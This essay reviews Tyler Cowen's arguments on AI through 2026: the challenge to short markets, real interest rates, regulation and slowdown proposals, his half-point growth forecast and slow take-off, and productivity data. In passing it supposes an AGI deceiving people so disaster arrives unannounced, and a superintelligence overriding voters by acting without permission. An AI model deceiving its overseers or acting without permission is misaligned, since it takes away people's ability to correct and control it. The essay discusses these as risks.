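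An example shows why many of them declined. An investor puts the chance of extinction within five years at 20 per cent, expects share prices to rise by 10 per cent a year until then, and shorts $10,000 of shares. If humanity survives, buying the shares back after five years costs about $16,100, a loss of $6,100. If humanity dies out, the short still loses money until the end, and a crash on the last day would leave no time to spend the winnings. Raising the chance of extinction to 80 per cent would not make the bet worthwhile, because the investor still could not profit in time to use the money.

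Cowen disputes the assumption that prices would rise until the catastrophe. At a conference in Berkeley, several people worried about AI insisted to him that it would come as a complete surprise, because an AGI would be good at deception. He replied that this amounted to predicting that twenty more years of events and argument would persuade no additional investors, and he asked why, in that case, anyone should hold the view now.

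This reply assumes that persuaded investors will sell. They may buy instead, because an AI powerful enough to be dangerous is also likely to be profitable. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost of a November 2024 essay, reports this argument for holding AI shares. The worriers' ideas are also more persuasive than Cowen suggested. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control.

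In another post Cowen listed ten answers he considered mistaken, including "If the world is ending soon, what do I need money for?" He left readers to find the mistakes with help from an AI. One reader consulted Claude, which agreed with Cowen that there are many outcomes between normal life and extinction. But when the reader asked for protection against a disaster that might come any time in the next four to twenty years, Claude found no suitable product on the market.

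The journalist Tom Chivers raised the objection about rising prices. He expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone, so a short would probably lose money and would be pointless if everyone died. Cowen quoted him in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026) and changed the proposed bet. Worriers could hold shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. These give the owner the right to sell at a fixed price far below today's, so they are cheap and pay only in a severe crash. Cowen argued that many of the bad scenarios include a frightening period in which the owner could cash in. If markets are bad at pricing such risks, as some worriers say, the options are a bargain.

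This version is much better because it lets someone profit from a boom and still insure against a disaster, though it remains costly. If an AI crash that leaves time to cash in has a 1 per cent chance each year, options that paid only in such a crash would have to return a hundred times their price to break even. Insurance can be worth buying on worse terms than that, and these options would also pay in an ordinary crash. But the buyer has to believe in a catastrophe that is slow enough to frighten investors and mild enough for exchanges to keep paying.

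The challenge was still current in September 2026, when Yglesias (2026) replied to it in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* He predicted that Cowen would reject his reply. The worriers he knew gave mostly bullish advice. They had told him to buy Nvidia, which paid off well, and some recommended call options on share indexes, which make money only if prices rise a lot. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might then kill everyone. The first belief matters more to an investor, and the opposing view is that AI is a bubble. Yglesias found it "a little embarrassing" that the worriers' position was so hard to tell apart from optimism.

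In August, Cowen had already dismissed long positions as easy bets, because someone who is wrong about AI still earns a normal return on shares. That is true of index funds but not of call options, which expire worthless if prices do not rise far enough. But buying calls shows only that a person expects a boom, not that they also expect a catastrophe, so Cowen is right that these investments do not answer his challenge.

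Cowen draws the wrong conclusion from the worriers' failure to buy puts. He wrote that perhaps they sense deep down that AI "really won't be that bad after all". But people fail to insure against many things they sincerely fear. Cowen himself fears nuclear war, and nobody would try to estimate that danger from his investments. At most, the challenge tests whether the worriers are sincere.

Real interest rates (rates after inflation) are a better test of what investors expect. In a standard model, the long-term rate is roughly ρ + h + θg. Here ρ is people's impatience, h is the yearly chance that they will not live to be repaid, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. A 20 per cent chance of extinction over ten years is about 2.2 per cent a year, so rates would be about 2.2 percentage points higher if everyone believed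 in it. This would happen even if nobody foresaw a crash, because people who expect to die sooner have less reason to save.

The corresponding bet is to borrow and spend. A worrier who borrows $10,000 for ten years at 2 per cent above inflation will owe about $12,200. If there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction before the loan is due, the expected repayment is only about $9,750, and the worrier has the use of the money either way. However, a boom also raises rates, through g, so high rates could reflect either fear or optimism, while low rates would be evidence against both. Government borrowing and central banks affect rates too, which makes a small fear of extinction hard to detect.

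### Regulation and the slowdown proposals of 2026

Cowen's doubts about regulating AI start with how general the technology is. In a syndicated Bloomberg column, he argued that AI's uses are hard to predict and that users, rather than the AI company, may be to blame for some of the harm. He thought similar regulatory demands on the printing press would have been unwise, and that licensing tends to end in bureaucratic or political squabbling.

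By 2026 he was also worried about the American government. On 15 March The Free Press published his column *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with a subtitle warning that America's enemies would not put brakes on AI. In the closing passage, which he quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he wrote that the biggest risk was that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". He had America in mind, and gave the Vietnam War as an example of what it could do. He recommended fast technological progress, capitalism and prudent military procurement. His worry about the government makes his argument about China harder to sustain. In 2023 he had counted longer American dominance as a benefit of AI, but a bigger lead also leaves America less constrained.

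In July he signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement asking economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" needed to steer AI so that it benefits society. His signature does not commit him to any particular rule, so it is not necessarily a change of heart. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) attributes the statement's broad support to wording that was kept vague. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed because he wants to redirect AI away from replacing workers. John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, objected, saying he was glad no policymaker had steered the steam engine. Cowen had said something similar about the printing press.

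A few weeks later a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI. "Not much", Cowen answered in an August column. He conceded that there might be a bubble and that large AI companies might go bankrupt. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund focused on AI, had just lost $35 billion in two weeks. But Amazon and Google kept growing after the dot-com crash, and he expected AI to do the same. The comparison works for a financial crash, because new owners can buy the chips and carry on, but not for a law against training larger models, which would bind the new owners too.

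The following month, industry leaders began asking for a slowdown. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) reports that on the weekend of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies, including his own, to slow their work. Alexander explains Amodei's phrase "pace the frontier" as coordinating to slow AI progress. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) also refers to commitments from the leaders of OpenAI and other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that Amodei then wrote a second essay, setting out five things that AI legislation should include and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own. He adds that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, similar to the monitoring Aschenbrenner proposed in 2023.

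Cowen returned to regulation in a post on 22 October. EconoTimes' *Tyler Cowen Says AI Rules May Overreach* (2026) summarises him as arguing that AI can stay lightly regulated for now, because much of the American economy ends up overregulated and the rules will have "decades, maybe centuries, to catch up". He gave no data and did not define what would count as too much or too little oversight. His argument is reasonable for harms that a later law can correct, but not for extinction or a permanent loss of control.

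Cowen did not tie the October post to any specific American proposal, so it does not show what he thought of Amodei's plan. The plan weakens one of his objections from 2023, that a slowdown would drive talent out of America's most innovative companies, because the heads of some of those companies were now asking for a slowdown. A slowdown by American companies alone would still leave his objection about China unanswered.

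## 2023 to 2026: transformative AI with slow economic effects

Cowen has made large claims about AI but has never forecast that it would raise growth by much. In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2023), he guessed that AI would add between a quarter and half of a percentage point to annual American growth. Some analysts thought at the time that it might let the economy grow by 30 per cent a year. He ended the column with the reminder that "not everything is a matter of intelligence". By late 2024 he had settled on half a point, and he kept to that estimate through 2025 and 2026 while the models improved enormously.

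### The half-point forecast

Few people would notice an extra half a percentage point of economic growth in any single year, but it makes a large difference if it lasts. An economy that grows 2 per cent a year doubles in about 35 years, whereas at 2.5 per cent it doubles in about 28. In Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI* (2023), Cowen applied the two rates to American income per person, then close to $80,000. After fifty years it would be almost $215,000 at the lower rate and almost $275,000 at the higher one.

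He based the guess on history. British growth averaged only about 0.6 per cent a year from 1760 to 1780, a period often considered the take-off of the Industrial Revolution, and about 2.4 per cent in its strongest period, from 1831 to 1873. Each advance had to wait for others. A steel factory might need a railway, for example, and the railway companies had to agree on a track width. Cowen also pointed out that the development of Korea, China and India had brought a huge number of capable people into the world economy, yet American growth was slower than in the 1960s. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because American growth might have slowed even more without them.

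In January 2026 he told TBPN, an online technology show, that an extra full point of growth was possible but he would not make it his main forecast. He said a full point would roughly cover the cost of America's government debt, while half a point left the outcome in doubt. The description of his May keynote, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), describes growth rising from about 2 to 2.5 per cent and calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

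### The claim that o3 was AGI

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously". In a follow-up note, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he admitted that quite simple questions could still trick the model, but said that it "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast range of topics.

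The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025), in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy*, called the argument "half-assed" and complained that Cowen ignored prominent sceptics. Good evidence supported Marcus. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored about 3 per cent, while ordinary people averaged 60 per cent. Newer models have closed that gap, but in April 2025 it was a large exception to "across the board". Much of the disagreement was about the definition of AGI. In July Cowen told TBPN that he was using the original definition, a system that passes the Turing test (conversing well enough to be taken for a person) and matches experts on intellectual tasks. o3 was not close to meeting a stricter standard, such as doing most of the work of an office job without help.

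Cowen could call o3 AGI and still expect slow growth because he was describing what a system can do when somebody asks it a question. Economic output also depends on how many people ask, what they ask, and what they can do with the answer. In the April post he wrote that AGI was "not much of a social event per se", since people would take a long time to learn to use it properly. AGI in his sense is therefore much less important than AGI in most arguments about AI risk, which concern systems that can act on their own over long periods.

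### Why Cowen expects a slow take-off

A take-off is a period in which AI's capabilities or its economic effects accelerate sharply. Cowen (2025) made nine points about economic take-off in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, a post of 3 February. The last was that the others did not rely on pessimism about the technology.

Cowen began with the cost disease, named after the economists William Baumol and William Bowen. A string quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did two centuries ago, but musicians' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Sectors whose productivity grows slowly therefore tend to take up a larger share of the economy. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that government consumption made up 18 per cent of the American economy, health care almost 20 and education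 6 or 7. He said that these sectors and non-profits together made up half of the economy, and that replacing the organisations that failed to use AI might take thirty years.

Total growth is roughly the average of growth in each sector, weighted by size. If one half of the economy speeds up from 2 to 3 per cent growth a year while the other stays at 2, total growth rises to 2.5 per cent. For the whole economy to grow by 20 per cent while the slow half stayed at 2, the fast half would have to grow by 38. The cost disease makes rapid total growth harder to reach over time. If the fast sector shrank to 40 per cent of the economy as its products became cheaper, a one-point rise in its growth would add only 0.4 points to the total.

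Cowen probably overestimates the slow half of the economy, because his categories overlap. Government consumption includes most public schooling, and non-profit organisations run many hospitals and universities. His figure for the fast sectors matters more, because the one-point speed-up is an assumption and doesn't follow from the arithmetic. If those sectors sped up by ten points, total growth would rise by half that, or five points.

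Cowen argues that even the fast sectors would be held back by human bottlenecks, the people, rules and institutions that limit how quickly better technology raises output. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new drugs no faster, patients get few of them any sooner. Energy shortages, slow adopters and employees who hate AI have a similar effect. Cowen told The Economist that the stronger AI gets, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

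He takes this further with the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. A basketball team with one poor defender concedes points through that player however good the other four are. Cowen thinks people will soon be the weakest members of teams that include AI. Most people could not tell how much better a future model was than o3, so much of its extra intelligence would go to waste when it worked with them. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more. But an inventor usually keeps only a small part of an invention's value, so clever people could benefit everyone else much more than the pay gap suggests.

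Cowen also argues that diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, usually takes longer than even sophisticated observers expect. Electricity arguably took up to forty years, though he expects AI to be quicker. He thinks standard growth models will not give reliable answers, because AI is less like extra workers or capital than like "some Star Trek technology" that fell into the backyard and must be fitted in with everything else. American growth has rarely stayed far from 2 per cent for long, for reasons he admits he cannot model, and he warns against confidence in any forecast far from that figure. He calls his own half-point estimate "very much a guess".

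Finally, he noted that market prices did not point to a rapid transformation. That evidence has since become less clear. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) says the ten-year Treasury rate rose by roughly one percentage point over the year to October 2026. He reports that most people attribute most of the rise to AI spending, though he is not sure they are right. Even if they are, a rise caused by heavy borrowing to build data centres does not show that markets expect explosive growth.

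### Mowshowitz and the possibility of superintelligence

Patel had pressed Cowen on most of these points, asking, for example, why the cost disease would still apply if every barbershop could have a thousand times as many workers. Cowen replied that the barbershop was one example of a general rule that when one input becomes abundant, each extra unit of it is worth less and the scarce inputs matter more. He said that most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to supply it is not scarce.

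Patel also brought up China, which grew by about 10 per cent a year for decades. Cowen answered that it had started from an income of about $200 a head. Poor countries can grow quickly by copying what richer ones have already invented, so China does not show that a rich country could grow as fast. Still, China's growth shows that people and institutions can adapt to growth several times faster than 2 per cent a year when the technology is available. If AI supplied the inventions, America might be in a similar position.

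Mowshowitz criticised the interview at length in January 2025. He said the half-point forecast made sense to him only if he assumed an "AI Fizzle", in which AI stops well short of superintelligence (AI far better than people at practically all mental work). He accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, a play on the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work. To Mowshowitz, Cowen seemed to think the economy could use only so much intelligence, whereas he himself expected abundant intelligence to find new uses and ways around obstacles. He accepted that energy could be a bottleneck, but argued that an economy that ran short of it because of AI would already have grown a great deal.

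He also argued that Cowen's own estimates implied more growth than Cowen forecast. One of these estimates was Cowen's remark to Patel that a drug that would have taken twenty years might now take ten. If AI doubled the speed of every project already under way, the next ten years would deliver twenty years' worth of results. If this happened across all innovation, the growth that innovation produces would double for a decade. For this to add only half a percentage point in an economy growing at 2 per cent, the doubling would have to apply to only about a quarter of growth. Cowen may well think it does, but he has not said so.

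Cowen's best reply is that political opposition will slow AI's effects. He told Patel that once AI starts to change what the world looks like, many people will oppose it simply because they raised their children for a different kind of life. Greater intelligence would not remove that obstacle, because voters and officials can reject a good argument. A superintelligence could get past them only by persuading nearly everyone or by acting without permission. The forecast of slow growth therefore depends on people keeping the power to refuse. Mowshowitz expects them to lose it, so the two men's disagreement about growth comes largely from their earlier disagreement about control.

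### Jones's weak links

In an earlier model by Charles Jones of Stanford, growth depends on how many people are looking for new ideas, so billions of AI researchers could make growth explode. Cowen rejected this, telling Patel it was "far too much a one-factor model". But in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes a more careful version of Cowen's own case and reaches a similar conclusion about the coming decades. He argues that production is a chain of tasks, and that the tasks people still have to do will limit the rest. For example, a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting, even though a computer can invert it almost instantly.

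Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, explains the history behind it. American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1870. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet did not raise that rate, and perhaps the economy needed all of them just to maintain it. A desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion.

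Jones calculates, as an illustration, that if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which he treats as half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent. A standard formula shows where a number like this comes from. If inputs with a share s of total costs become unlimited, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily producers can use more of one input in place of another. It lies between 0 and 1 when the inputs are weak links. With s at one half and σ at 0.2, the multiplier is 1.19, which matches Jones's figure. Automating 90 per cent of inputs would raise output by 78 per cent, and automating 99 per cent would only about triple it. This is why Jones thinks a real acceleration will not come until machines do nearly everything.

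A gain of 19 per cent over thirty years is about 0.6 percentage points a year, close to Cowen's guess. But the result depends heavily on σ. If σ is 0.5, automating half of the inputs doubles output, and if it is 0.8, output rises sixteenfold. When Mowshowitz claims that intelligence can find ways around bottlenecks, he is in effect claiming that σ is high or that AI will raise it. Nobody has measured σ for AI far more capable than today's. In slides from February 2026, Jones also sets out both a "business as usual" scenario and one of dramatic acceleration, in which AI agents automate most coding and help to produce better algorithms and better agents.

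His article also includes a warning missing from Cowen's post. Weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link. An AI that was superhuman only at software would do little for total output, but a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so slow growth is not evidence that AI is safe.

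### The evidence by late 2026

American businesses outside farming produced 2.1 per cent more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Productivity had grown 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the August 2026 edition of the bureau's *Productivity and Costs*.

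AI is probably not the main cause of the 0.6-point difference, even though it is about the size of Cowen's forecast. Productivity was already growing steadily after the pandemic, as Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) notes, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The current rate also equals the average since 1947. If AI were the main cause, growth should have risen as the models improved, but productivity growth across the business sector fell from 3.0 per cent in 2024 to 2.2 per cent in 2025.

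These figures ought to show AI's effects early because they leave out government and non-profit organisations, which Cowen expects to be among the slowest to use it. Nonfarm businesses produce about 76 per cent of GDP, so their productivity growth would have to rise by about two-thirds of a point to account for the whole half point. Even that is hard to detect, because growth varies by more than that from quarter to quarter. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that growth went from an annual rate of 0.8 per cent in the first quarter to 3.6 per cent in the third. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate of growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent a year after revisions and one new quarter of data. Over six years, the increase amounts to about as much extra output as Cowen expects AI to add in two and a half.

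GDP growth looks more impressive, at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4 per cent. This spending to build AI counts towards GDP whether or not using AI later makes anybody more productive. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out that much of the equipment was imported, so its net contribution to GDP was smaller. Baker adds that the spending draws workers and materials away from other projects, and that construction of business structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025.

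So the statistics cannot confirm or rule out Cowen's estimate of half a percentage point of extra growth. They show that growth had not reached 20 or 30 per cent by the autumn of 2026, but most people who predict such growth expect it to follow a further leap in AI capabilities.

The evidence on this point fits Cowen's view much less well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original results it doubled about every four months, or grew roughly eightfold a year. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows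 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the method in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found the doubling time reliable to within 10 per cent, although a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.

The tasks behind the trend mostly have answers that a computer can check. The models did worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Jones's account, in which people still have to choose the question, but it doesn't guarantee that they always will have to.

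Another study that month looked at whether AI was speeding up its own development. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. It found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

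AI companies are about the easiest places for AI to spread, because their staff are enthusiastic and don't need a regulator's approval to try a new algorithm. The finding is therefore little guide to how fast a hospital will change, but it weakens the argument that slow diffusion means slow progress in AI itself. If that progress leads to superintelligence before hospitals and universities have adapted, the half-point forecast will have been based on the wrong kind of AI.

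### The decline of marginalist economics

Cowen expects research to change much faster than the economy. In *The Marginal Revolution*, a free monograph published in March, Cowen (2026) traces the rise and decline of marginalism, the idea that the value of something depends on how much of it a person already has. People need water to live, but most have plenty, so an extra glass is worth little. Three economists published versions of this idea in the early 1870s, and the theory of supply and demand grew out of it.

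He argues that economists now have less use for this kind of intuition, starting in finance. In the 1960s they reasoned that investors dislike risk, so shares that rise and fall more with the market should pay more on average. By 1992 they had found that this measure of risk explained returns very poorly. One recent machine-learning model makes pricing errors 54.8 per cent smaller than a classic six-factor model, but it uses 360,000 factors, too many for anyone to have an intuition about. Language models can already simulate bidders in auctions, and other programs generate hypotheses that experts had missed. Cowen expects new methods to arrive "at flood-like speeds".

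This is compatible with his growth forecast, because he expects other fields to take longer than finance. Finance was bound to change early because it has excellent data and huge rewards for being right. He also says that most economists haven't yet noticed the new methods for automating social science, and their failure to notice is a human bottleneck in his own profession.

New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) objects that Cowen confuses prediction with understanding. A language model can produce excellent prose without showing anyone how language works, and even its makers do not fully understand the model. The objection is fair and applies beyond linguistics. Cowen's case for slow growth itself relies on intuitive marginalism, because it treats intelligence like water, worth less at the margin as it becomes plentiful. Yet he suggests in his monograph that economic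 intuitions may never have been very strong, and writes of the future of economics that "it is hard to see even one move ahead". If so, he should trust his own argument about bottlenecks less.

### Forecasting growth while doubting forecasts

In March 2023 Cowen had said that nobody can foresee the medium- or long-term results of a transformative technology. His forecast of extra growth over the next thirty or forty years seems to contradict that. He can reasonably answer that overall growth can be predictable even when the details are not. Nobody in 1926 could have described the internet, but a forecast that American income per person would grow by about 2 per cent a year for the next century would have been roughly right.

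This defence is weak because a steady record can end. Patel asked what Cowen would have said to a farmer in 2000 BC who heard that growth would one day be many times faster and started talking about bottlenecks. Cowen joked that he and the farmer would agree that it was going to take a long time. The farmer's doubts would have been right for more than 3,000 years before growth sped up. Growth has stayed near 2 per cent in a period when every new technology still left people with most of the work, and the dispute is about whether AI will do the same.

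An agnostic should also allow for a wider range of outcomes. Cowen's half point is his most likely case, not an average of all the possibilities. Suppose he gave a 90 per cent chance to growth of 2.5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance to growth of 10 per cent. His most likely figure would still be 2.5 per cent, but the average would be 3.25 per cent. The expected boost from AI would then be 1.25 points, more than twice his half point.

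Cowen's prediction that AI will do more good than harm is harder to defend, because it depends on people staying in control of AI. The record of past economic growth can't show that they will, because people were in control throughout that period.
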